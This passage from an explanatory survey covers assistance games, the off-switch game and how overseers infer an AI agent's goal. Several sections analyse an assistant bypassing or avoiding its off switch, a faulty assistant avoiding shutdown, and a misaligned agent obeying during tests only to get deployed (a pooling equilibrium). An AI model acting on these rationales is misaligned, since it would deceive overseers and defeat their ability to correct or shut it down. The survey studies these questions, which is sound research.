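If the user starts at the side, the assistant still thinks B is more likely, so it puts a block on top to complete B. If the user starts on top, the assistant is certain of B and adds a block at the side. The pair therefore builds B whatever the user does, even if the user wants A. If the prior probability of A is b, its probability after a block at the side is 2b/(1 + b), which is below one half whenever b is below one third. Assuming that the user is more rational doesn't help, because both openings are equally good for someone who wants B.

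A user can remove the ambiguity by always starting on top when they want B. This costs nothing, and a block at the side then means A with certainty. The average reward depends on whether the assistant interprets the user's actions by the rule the user actually follows:

| | User acts as if alone | User signals |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant assumes the user acts as if alone | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Assistant assumes the user signals | 1.2 | 2.0 |

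In the top left cell, neither party gains by changing alone, as with the linear rules in Witsenhausen's problem. But here the user can start signalling without loss, and the assistant then gains by changing its response. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one such round of adjustment reaches an optimal solution in any game where the user's actions come to identify every goal without sacrificing reward. An assistant that occasionally errs does so less often after an unambiguous action, which gives the user a reason to adjust.

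They argue that an assistant should expect signals even if its model of the user is inaccurate, because this gives the user more control over the result. In the example, expecting signals does let a user who knows the convention obtain either shape. But the value of 1.2 shows the risk when the user doesn't know the convention. If they want B but happen to start at the side, the assistant becomes certain that they want A.

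### Searching over the user's rules

The coordinator's problem grows quickly with the number of objectives, because a rule specifies a user action for every objective. With three possible user actions and six objectives, there are 3⁶ = 729 rules. If the assistant also has three actions, the coordinator must choose among 2,187 combinations of a rule and an assistant action at each step.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid listing the rules. Fix a plan for the assistant, including its response to each user action. The user knows θ, so the best user action under each objective can be computed separately:

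V(s, θ) = R(s; θ) + γ maxₕ Σ P(s′ | s, h, a) V′ₕ(s′, θ)

Here γ is the discount factor, the sum runs over the next states s′, and V′ₕ is the value of the plan the assistant will follow after seeing h. With three actions and six objectives, this takes 18 evaluations in each state instead of a search through 729 rules. The result is still optimal, because the average reward under a fixed assistant plan is a weighted sum over objectives, and the user's action under one objective doesn't affect the term for another.

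Malik and colleagues tested the method on a cooking task with two ingredients, in which the assistant didn't know which recipe the user wanted. The user and the assistant could each prepare either ingredient or wait.

| Possible recipes | Joint choices per step | Standard method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 81 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 6 | 2,187 | ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

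The solutions contained signals that an observer might mistake for idleness. In a version with three ingredients, the user wanted either tomato soup or a sandwich. In the optimal solution, the user prepared tomatoes if they wanted soup and waited if they wanted a sandwich. Waiting wasted a turn, but preparing meat or bread would not have shown which dish they wanted, because either ingredient could have been for either dish. An assistant that expected the user to cook as if alone would give waiting a probability of zero under both recipes, so it could not use Bayes' rule to infer the recipe from the wait.

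The method also allows for imperfect users if one replaces the maximum over h with any probability distribution that depends on the values of the user's actions, such as one that makes worse mistakes less likely. In simulations with four recipes, pairs in which the user signalled prepared the right dish more than 90% of the time, even when the user made such mistakes. When the user cooked as if alone, the rate was about 70% for a rational user and 40% for an error-prone one. Malik and colleagues also found some signs of signalling in a small pilot study with people, but they call it very preliminary.

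All these solutions assume that the user and assistant already have matching strategies. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how the two could learn such strategies over many rounds. The user's preference may differ from round to round, and the assistant sees the reward after each one, unlike in the original game. With ten preferences and five actions for each player, there are about 30 billion pairs of strategies, but the paper's algorithms run in polynomial time. Over many rounds, they earn at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

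The user's algorithm rarely changes its rule, which gives the assistant time to learn what each action means. But the guarantee requires the user to follow this algorithm, so it applies more naturally to two cooperating programs than to a person using a program.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used the same model in *The Off-Switch Game* to ask when an assistant would let its user switch it off. The assistant can take an action immediately, bypassing the switch; turn itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the user to allow it or press the switch. The user knows the action's value, U, but the assistant has only a belief about it.

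Suppose the action is worth +2 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 on average. A rational user will allow the action if it is worth +2 and press the switch if it is worth −1, so deferring to the user is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2 on average, which is 0.4 more than acting immediately.

In general, if the user allows an action of value U with probability π(U), the gain from waiting is

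Δ = E[π(U) U] − max(E[U], 0)

With a rational user, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the assistant thinks the action could be either good or bad, because the user's decision then provides information about the sign of U.

Certainty equivalence removes this reason to defer. An assistant that treated the mean of 0.8 as the true value would expect a rational user to allow the action, so it would value waiting at 0.8 too. It would then be indifferent between acting and waiting, and any loss from waiting or chance of user error would make it bypass the switch. The mean was enough in the second phase of the paperclip task because no more information could arrive, but here the user can still provide some.

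The benefit also depends on the assistant having the right model of the user. Suppose the assistant models the user as pressing the switch at random 40% of the time. Waiting then appears to be worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, which is less than acting. An informed user would press the switch just as often, but only when the action was bad.

### Mistaken users and confident assistants

Users make mistakes. If the user makes the wrong decision with probability ε whatever the action's value, waiting is worth 1.2 − 1.6ε, which is more than 0.8 only when ε is below 25%. As the assistant becomes more confident that the action is good, it tolerates fewer mistakes:

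| Probability that the action is worth +2 | Value of acting immediately | Value of waiting for a faultless user | Error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 25% |
| 0.80 | 1.40 | 1.60 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 1.85 | 1.90 | 2.6% |
| 0.99 | 1.97 | 1.98 | 0.5% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a similar trade-off for an assistant whose belief about U is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ²:

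Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(override)

Here π′ is the slope of π, and an override is a user decision that goes against the assistant's best guess. The first term is large when the assistant is uncertain and the user's approval depends strongly on the action's value. The second is the loss that overrides would cause if they happened at random.

Some loss of deference is desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the unaccompanied toddler it is taking to preschool. They also reject making an assistant more uncertain than the evidence warrants, because it would then propose worse actions.

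Critics of this approach object that an assistant which keeps learning about θ will eventually have no reason to defer. This may not matter if the assistant's confidence is justified, because an assistant that knows what the user wants no longer needs correcting on that point. But suppose it assigns a probability of 0.99 to the good outcome when the evidence supports only 0.6, and the user errs 5% of the time. The assistant will bypass the switch and earn 0.8 on average, although waiting would have earned 1.12.

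The assistant also may not need to learn from the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant with another source of information might disable the switch, use that source to learn the action's value, and then decide whether to act. In the example, if the information were free and perfect, this would be worth 1.2, the same as waiting for a faultless user and more than waiting for one who makes mistakes.

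### A reward with the wrong sign

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when the assistant's model of the reward is wrong. An assistant chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. With probability 0.1, a programming error flips the sign of the θ term in the assistant's reward function, so that it values the risky action at 2 + 52θ. The assistant doesn't consider that its reward function could be wrong.

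A faulty assistant values the risky action at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that action whatever the user orders and however much it learns about θ. In 5% of cases the assistant is faulty and θ is 1, which contributes −2.5 to the expected reward. All other cases together can contribute at most 1.45, so no user strategy makes the assistant worth having. Adding an off switch partway along the risky path doesn't help, because the faulty assistant prefers even a reward of 2 to shutting down.

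This doesn't contradict the result about rational users, which requires the assistant to have a correct belief about the action's value. The faulty assistant may have the right probabilities for θ, but it attaches the wrong reward to one value of θ, so more evidence about θ won't correct the error. One could add the possibility of a sign error to the list of objectives, but Carey argues that the list would then have to cover everything else that might go wrong, which is computationally intractable.

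Carey's alternative is to program the assistant to obey the off switch without evaluating the order. The user can then order the safe action and press the switch if the assistant takes the risky path anyway. A working assistant yields 1 and a faulty one yields 0, for an average of 0.9. Only one small part of the program has to be correct for this to work.

But a faulty assistant may be able to avoid the situations in which the switch works. A large reward for shutting down would make even a working assistant shut down. Carey also considers a reward exactly equal to what the assistant would expect from continuing. The assistant would then leave the switch alone if avoiding it slightly reduced its expected reward, but even a slight increase would lead it to avoid the switch.

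### When the assistant knows something too

In the original off-switch game, the user knows everything the assistant knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one of its examples, an assistant has a program for deleting files on the user's computer. The program is compatible with only one version of the operating system, either the old or the new. Only the assistant knows which version that is, and only the user knows which version the computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the program is worth 0.

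| Value of running the program | Program for the old version | Program for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks before running a program. A user with the old version would get an average reward of −1 by agreeing, so they refuse, while a user with the new version would get an average of +2, so they agree. The expected reward is therefore 1. The pair can do better if the assistant runs old-version programs without asking and asks only about new-version ones. The user can then infer from a request that the program is for the new version, and they agree only if their computer has it. This raises the expected reward to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

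The assistant therefore bypasses a perfectly rational user, even though it shares the user's goal. In a quarter of cases it runs a program that an informed user would have stopped, but the damage is small and the assistant's requests become more informative.

Full communication can solve the problem. If the assistant could say which program it had, the user could make every decision correctly, and always asking would be worth 2. Garber and colleagues prove that when the assistant can communicate everything it observes, there is an optimal solution in which it always defers. But partial improvements can make the assistant ask less often. In one variant, giving the user more detail about their own operating system raises the best expected reward from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant goes from always asking to asking about only one type of program. Allowing the assistant more messages can have the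 same effect if it still can't communicate everything.

### Building houses in Minecraft

The assistance games above are small enough to solve exactly or nearly so. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a much larger game, based on Minecraft. A user builds a house in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. The reward for placing or removing a block is +1 if it brings the building closer to the plan and −1 if it takes it further away.

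The researchers made the problem manageable by training the assistant against a fixed model of the user. The user's rule is then part of the environment, so the assistant faces an ordinary POMDP. This avoids searching for a matching pair of strategies, but how well the assistant works then depends on how closely the model resembles real people.

The first attempt used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the assistant's behaviour directly from the reward. The assistant had to learn to predict the plan and to act on its predictions at the same time, from a noisy reward that also depended on the user's moves. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing.

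AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. One part of its neural network estimates the probability of each type of block in each cell, and another predicts the user's next action. The training episodes supply the true plan as a label, much as the simulated market supplied the true regime to Macrì and colleagues' trader. Other parts of the network suggest actions and estimate future rewards.

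The assistant then plans by Monte Carlo tree search. In each simulated future, it tries an action, samples a user response and re-estimates the plan from the resulting history. Because each simulated user action can change the estimate, the search accounts for future learning instead of treating the current estimate as the truth.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the methods on houses that the assistants had not seen in training, using a simulated user that imitated human players:

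| Assistant | Share of house completed | User's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO with an extra incentive to place correct blocks | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did equally well with its search turned off after training, so its advantage doesn't come from extra computation during use. The network had learned to choose good actions directly.

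Choosing a user model was difficult. Models trained only to maximise reward completed about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people completed 25%. Models trained only to imitate people predicted individual actions well but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. The final model used imitation to suggest actions and planning to choose among them. It completed 75% of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for people.

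With this user model, AssistanceZero reduced the user's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to predict what users would do next reduced them only to 240, and further training on examples from an expert human assistant didn't help (241). These two methods resemble the first stages of training a language model. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test the usual next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, because they thought people would find it hard to judge single moves in the game.

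Sixteen people also built houses with different assistants. Participants needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant trained on expert examples and 4.0 for an expert human assistant. Several participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the user removed a block or two, it removed the other extra blocks.

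This is good evidence that an assistant can infer a complicated goal and act on it while still learning. It provides little evidence about shutdown, since the game had no off switch and a mistake affected only one block. The set of possible goals was also correct by design, so the experiment doesn't test Carey's objection.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way. One model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to it, and another model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions when a request was ambiguous. But it would learn what users' messages mean from a simulated user, so it could misread real people who express themselves differently.

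## An overseer inferring an agent's goal from its actions

In an assistance game, an AI system tries to work out what a person wants. An overseer has the reverse problem of working out what goal an AI agent is pursuing. The overseer can treat this as filtering, with the agent's goal as the hidden state and its actions as the observations. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning.

### Updating the odds between two goals

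The filter needs an observation model, which here is the probability of each action under each goal. A common choice is Boltzmann rationality. Let Q_g(s, a) be the total reward, by the standard of goal g, from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The agent then picks a with probability

P(a | s, g) = exp(βQ_g(s, a)) / Z_g(s)

where Z_g(s) is the sum of exp(βQ_g(s, a′)) over all available actions a′. An agent with β = 0 acts at random, and one with a very large β almost always takes the best action.

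If the goal stays fixed, the filter has no prediction step. Each action multiplies the odds of goal 1 against goal 2 by the ratio of its probabilities under the two goals, so

new log-odds = old log-odds + β[Q₁(s, a) − Q₂(s, a)] − log[Z₁(s)/Z₂(s)]

Suppose a robot stands in a corridor with a coin at the left end and an exit at the right. Its goal is either the coin or the exit, and each step costs 1 until it gets there. When the robot is d steps from its goal, a step towards the goal leads to a total cost of d, and a step away leads to d + 2. With β = 0.5, the robot steps towards its goal with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. A step to the right therefore adds 1 to the log-odds that the exit is the goal, and a step to the left subtracts 1. Starting from even odds, three steps to the right raise the probability that the exit is the goal to 0.73, then 0.88, then 0.95.

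An overseer who assumed β = 2 would assign probability 0.98 to one goal after a single step. But if the true β is 0.5, a robot heading for the coin takes its first step to the right 27% of the time, and the overseer would then be nearly certain of the wrong goal.

### Inferring goals from imperfect plans

To compute Q, the overseer has to solve a planning problem for every candidate goal. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Tan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) avoids most of this work by assuming that the agent plans as it goes. In this model, the agent searches for a plan until a randomly chosen budget runs out, follows the partial plan, and then searches again. The observer keeps a set of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan, and extends a plan only when the observed actions go beyond it.

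The researchers compared this method with a Boltzmann filter on four tasks. For each method, the table gives the share of cases in which it ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the agent's actions, and its average computing time per step.

| Task | Possible goals | Plan-based method | Boltzmann filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s |
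| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s |

The Boltzmann filter was at chance in two tasks because its computation of Q had not converged. When the researchers let it concentrate its computation on the states the agent would visit, which an observer couldn't know in advance, its accuracy at this point was higher than the plan-based method's in all four tasks. The large differences in the table are therefore mainly due to computation. However, after only a quarter of the actions, the plan-based method was more accurate than this improved filter in three of the four tasks.

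The plan-based method's estimates were also closer to people's. In one maze, an agent went towards one gem and then turned back for a second key that it needed for another gem. When it turned back, people who were watching revised their estimates of its goal, and the plan-based method's estimate changed too. The Boltzmann filter kept rating the first gem as more likely, because it treats undoing a step as a fairly likely random error. Across ten such cases, the plan-based method's estimates correlated at 0.89 with the average estimates of eight people, compared with 0.51 for the Boltzmann filter.

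Most of the test behaviour came from the same planning model that the method assumed. With plans made by five people, accuracy was 79% in the maze and 73% in the block task, so the method can tolerate some error in its model of the agent.

Tan and colleagues gave the observer a short list of possible goals. A successor from the same group, *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), relaxes this restriction in the block task by proposing words that fit the letters stacked so far and then filtering them. Another successor, *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024), adds spoken instructions as evidence and uses a language model to estimate how likely each instruction is under each plan.

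### When two goals recommend the same actions

If the coin is instead next to the exit, every action has the same probability under both goals. The likelihood ratio is then always 1, so the log-odds stay at their initial value however many steps the overseer observes. No filter can identify the robot's goal from its behaviour in this corridor.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in a similar situation. The agent played CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles and avoids enemies to reach a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end and was the only source of reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. They call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent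 keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal.

An overseer could easily misread such a test by taking the coin to be at least part of the agent's goal, because an agent can also get the coin by accident. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while an agent that ignored the coin still ran into it in 55.50%. Getting the coin once therefore multiplies the odds that the coin is the agent's goal by at most 1/0.555, or 1.8.

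"Reaching the end of the level" is ambiguous too, since the agent might be heading for the wall there or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the critic's estimates of future reward were highest just before the wall. The actor and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin, so it is unclear which single goal an overseer should attribute to the whole system.

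The training data had the same ambiguity as the overseer's observations, because both goals earned full reward. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by placing the coin at random in only 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level later found coins anywhere in the level.

A few distinguishing levels may not be enough. If they make up 1% of training, an agent that fails in all of them loses only about 1% of its average reward, and training may stop improving the agent at that point. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation can persist when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the worst expected regret (regret is the reward lost compared with the best possible policy). In grid worlds,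 regret-based training methods were more robust than standard ones, although they did not always find the policy that minimises the worst expected regret.

When the actions are uninformative, the overseer's conclusion depends entirely on the prior, which an agent's training history may help to set. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents, in one or two stages, to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes. They then had each agent choose between two objects, using 276 different pairs. By giving each object a single score for each agent, they could predict which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly coherent, although nothing in training required this.

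The preferences also depended on the whole training history. After the second stage of training, agents were still attracted to features of the first stage's goal, even when those features were irrelevant to the second goal. Brown and Young could predict much of an agent's behaviour from a simple model of how a few such preferences change in training.

However, such a prior may not transfer between systems. Their agents usually responded more to shape than to colour, but an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

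### Which rewards fit the same behaviour

The theory of identifiability concerns what an overseer could learn from unlimited observation. In 1964, Rudolf Kalman asked whether an optimal control rule for a linear system reveals the quadratic cost it minimises. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterised the rewards that make an observed policy optimal in a problem with finitely many states. Many rewards always do, including a constant reward, under which every policy is optimal. Their algorithm selects the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin, but the observations don't establish that this is the true reward.

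Some of the ambiguity comes from reward shaping. Let γ be the discount factor and Φ any function of the state, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from s to s′. Suppose Φ is 10 in one room and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 0.9. Entering the room then earns an extra 9, and leaving it a step later costs 10, which is worth 9 at the time of entry. The extra payments cancel in the same way along any path, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. The ranking of plans doesn't change, so neither does the best policy.

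An overseer can learn more from an agent that makes mistakes than from one that acts perfectly. A perfectly rational agent's choices show only which action is best. A Boltzmann agent with two actions chooses the better one 73% of the time if their values of βQ differ by 1 and 88% of the time if they differ by 2, so the overseer can infer the size of the difference from how often the agent chooses each action.

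Even so, the reward remains ambiguous. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an agent that maximises reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour. The weight λ on the bonus plays the role of 1/β. They prove that a policy π is optimal for exactly the rewards of the form

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where T gives the probability of each next state s′, the sum runs over those states, and v can be any function of the state. With n states and k actions there are nk unknown rewards. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one, so n unknowns remain.

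The overseer has difficulty separating immediate from future reward. Suppose an agent can take a reward x now or a reward y one period later, with no other rewards, and λ is 1. The log-odds of taking x are x − γy. If the log-odds are 1 when γ is 0.5, x could be 1 and y could be 0, or x could be 3.5 and y could be 5. Now suppose the overseer also sees the agent act with γ = 0.9, and the log-odds are −1. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.4y = 2, so y is 5 and x is 3.5.

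Cao and colleagues prove that observing an agent act on the same reward under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determines that reward up to a constant. An overseer can rarely change an agent's discount factor but can often change its environment. Changing the environment has a dual effect, since it also changes how much the overseer can learn from the agent's actions. In the corridor, moving the coin to the opposite end from the exit makes the agent's steps informative about its goal.

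A second environment does not always help identify the reward. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the reward remains unidentifiable if shaping it differently in each environment can produce the same new reward in both.

### When the remaining ambiguity matters

An overseer doesn't need to resolve every ambiguity about an agent's reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat a source of data as sufficient for a decision if any two rewards that would produce the same data also lead to the same decision. By this test, ambiguity about reward shaping doesn't matter if the purpose is to compute the best policy in the environment where the data came from.

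The test is harder to pass if the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability. One reward function assigns 1 to both states, while another assigns 3 to X and −1 to Y. The action's expected reward is 1 under both functions, so an agent behaves identically under either. If the action always leads to Y after deployment, it is still worth 1 under the first function but −1 under the second.

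Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the transition probabilities change, a reward that fits the original behaviour perfectly can give the actions any expected values in the new environment. The result requires rewards that depend on the state an action leads to. If rewards depend only on the current state and action, this ambiguity disappears, though the ambiguity from shaping remains. An overseer who wants to predict how an agent will behave after deployment faces the harder problem of a changed environment, because deployment usually differs from the tests.

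All of this also assumes that the overseer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, a rule that converts any reward into a policy. The same policy could come from a sensible planner with a sensible reward, from a planner that always minimises reward combined with the opposite reward, or from a planner that ignores reward altogether.

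In the corridor, a robot that walks towards the coin could be a competent coin-seeker or a perfectly incompetent coin-avoider. These two explanations predict the same action in every environment, so varying the tests can't distinguish them. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either, because reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the description length. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the absurd explanations are among the simplest, though that part of their argument is informal because description length depends on the programming language.

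They conclude that one must add assumptions about the planner or the reward that behaviour alone can't justify. The Boltzmann formula is one such assumption, and Tan and colleagues' planning model is another. An overseer of an AI system has some evidence about this besides the behaviour, since the developers know what reward the training procedure increased. Such training would be unlikely to produce a system that reliably minimised its own reward. But this doesn't settle whether the CoinRun agent learned to pursue the coin or the end of the level.

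### When behaviour depends on the overseer

So far the agent has acted as it would if nobody were inferring its goal. If it takes the overseer's belief or decision rule into account, its actions are no longer exogenous, and the two are playing what economists call a signalling game.

Suppose an agent has either the intended goal or a different one. In a test, it can obey its instructions or take a forbidden resource. An agent with the intended goal always obeys. An agent with the other goal values the resource at 1 and being deployed at 10. The overseer deploys an agent only if the probability that it has the intended goal is at least 0.8, and never deploys one that took the resource.

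If the prior probability of the intended goal is 0.9, an obedient agent will be deployed, so an agent with the different goal obeys too. The overseer's posterior is then

P(intended | obeys) = (0.9 × 1) / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.9

This is a pooling equilibrium. Both kinds of agent behave alike, so the posterior stays at the prior no matter how many times the test is repeated. If deployment were worth only 0.5 to the agent with the different goal, it would take the resource, and one test would reveal the goal with certainty.

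With a prior of 0.5, neither pattern is stable. If both kinds of agent always obeyed, the posterior would stay at 0.5, the overseer would deploy nobody, and an agent with the different goal would do better by taking the resource. If agents with the different goal always took the resource, obedience would prove that an agent had the intended goal, and they would do better by obeying. In equilibrium, an agent with the different goal obeys 25% of the time, which raises the posterior after obedience to exactly 0.5/(0.5 + 0.125) = 0.8. The overseer deploys 10% of obedient agents, so an agent with the different goal gets an expected payoff of 1 whether it obeys or takes the resource.

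A stricter overseer might require a probability of 0.9. An agent with the different goal then obeys only 11% of the time, so the same obedience is stronger evidence. The two overseers therefore need different filters, because the observation model depends on the rule for acting on the belief. The cautious and reckless investors in the first section could share a filter because prices didn't respond to their attitudes.

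The agent can only adjust its behaviour in this way if it recognises the test. If it cannot tell tests from real use, it has to behave the same way in both, so how often it takes the resource in tests indicates how often it will do so in real use.

### Inferring beliefs from actions

An agent that adapts to the overseer's belief has to estimate that belief. Engineers have studied a military version of this problem, called inverse filtering. An adversary tracks a target through a noisy sensor and acts on the resulting belief. The target knows its own movements, sees the adversary's actions and tries to infer what the adversary believes. *Inverse Stochastic Filtering for Inverse Cognition in Counter-adversarial Systems* (Singh, 2025) gives the example of a target that uses such estimates to evade or deceive a radar.

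Mattila, Rojas and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Filtering for Hidden Markov Models with Applications to Counter-Adversarial Autonomous Systems*, recover the belief from the condition for an optimal action. If the adversary gives state i probability πᵢ and chooses u to minimise an expected cost c(i, u), then

Σᵢ πᵢ ∂c(i, u)/∂u = 0

Suppose the state i is 0 or 1 and an agent that takes action u incurs a cost of (i − u)². The agent's best action equals the probability it assigns to state 1, so an action of 0.7 reveals that this probability is 0.7. If the state can also be 2, the best action is the mean of the agent's belief. An action of 1 could then come from certainty about state 1 or from an even split between 0 and 2. An overseer can therefore infer the estimate of an adversary that acts by certainty equivalence, but not how uncertain the adversary is. If the adversary's actions don't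 depend on its belief, the overseer can't infer anything about that belief from them.

Mattila and colleagues can use a series of the adversary's beliefs to work out the switching probabilities and sensor accuracy used in its filter, and then its sensor readings. In a five-state example, about 50 beliefs were usually enough.

Their method works backwards from one optimal action at a time. The alternative is to run a filter over the adversary's possible beliefs, but *How to Calibrate your Adversary's Capabilities?* (Krishnamurthy and Rangaswamy, 2019) shows that the number of candidate beliefs grows exponentially. If the sensor has two possible readings, there are more than a million after 20 steps. Singh develops approximations for nonlinear and non-Gaussian systems, including some for when the model is unknown.

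An overseer could also use inverse filtering to find out what an agent believes. But Mattila and colleagues assume the adversary's costs are known, while inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes the agent's beliefs are known. If neither is known, the same action can have several explanations. A robot that walks to the right may have the exit as its goal, or it may have the coin as its goal and wrongly believe the coin is on the right.

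### Training an agent to be easier to read

Developers can train an agent whose actions reveal more, instead of building a better filter. Enriquez Fernandez and Bird (2026), in *Training Observable Control Policies to Expose Agent State Through Actions*, did this for a simulated aircraft that had to stay near a target on the ground. An observer used a version of the Kalman filter to try to estimate the aircraft's position and velocity from its steering commands alone.

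A policy trained only for the task tends to fly in a circle around the target. On a perfect circle, the steering command is the same everywhere, so it doesn't reveal where on the circle the aircraft is. The researchers therefore trained a second policy with an extra reward for the filter's accuracy. It also flew in rough circles, but in the example they show, the circle's centre was slightly to one side of the target.

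They tested each policy in 14,500 simulated flights. The second policy's median position error was about a quarter of that of the policy trained only for the task. Its final error was below 10 metres in about 90% of flights, compared with 60% for the task-only policy. Part of the improvement came from avoiding complete failures, since the filter lost track of the aircraft in 31.8% of flights under the task-only policy. With those flights excluded, the median error still fell from 3.85 to 1.29 metres.

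At the 80th percentile of flights, the task reward was only 1.2% lower (79.1 instead of 80.1), but training took nearly five times as many simulation steps. The filter also remained overconfident. In an example flight with the second policy, the true position was within one standard deviation of the estimate about a third of the time, compared with about two thirds for a well-calibrated filter.

The small loss suggests that many policies do the task almost equally well and that some are much easier to read. If the same is true of goals, developers might be able to train agents to act in ways that distinguish the intended goal from likely alternatives. But, as with the trading agent's filter, the training relied on a simulation that supplied the true hidden state. The filter also used the aircraft's exact policy as its observation model, whereas an overseer has to work out how an agent would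 behave under each candidate objective.

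## A language model asked about its own objective

An overseer can ask a language model what it is trying to do, whereas the overseer of a robot in a corridor can only watch it. The answer would be useful if the model could observe its own objective. It may not be able to, because a network in use normally doesn't receive its training reward. Experiments suggest that a model can't observe the reward but has some ability to observe the tendencies that training leaves behind.

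### Reward, disposition and statement

A disposition is a tendency that training leaves in the network's weights, such as agreeing with users or preferring risky bets. A latent objective is a disposition that affects the model's behavior across many situations. Both differ from the training reward, which is not part of the network, and from what a model says when asked about its reward or dispositions.

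Suppose the agent that learned to run to the end of every CoinRun level could also talk and had read descriptions of the game as a hunt for a coin. If asked about its goal, it would probably name the coin. That answer would match the reward but not the agent's behaviour, and it would have come from the descriptions rather than from anything the agent had found out about itself.

A model can also have a disposition without being able to describe it, just as people can ride a bicycle without being able to explain how they balance. The same weights produce the model's behaviour and its statements about that behaviour, but training may have shaped the two separately. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, point out that pretraining supplies plenty of text about how AI assistants behave, while no stage of ordinary training rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies. Even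 a correct statement about a disposition would not identify the reward, since many rewards can produce the same behaviour.

### Reporting a preference learned from examples

Researchers can test whether a model can describe a disposition by giving it one and then asking about it. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that showed a behaviour, such as choosing the riskier of two lotteries, but never described it. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) says that the models could then report with significant accuracy whether they were risk-seeking or risk-averse, even with no examples in their prompts.

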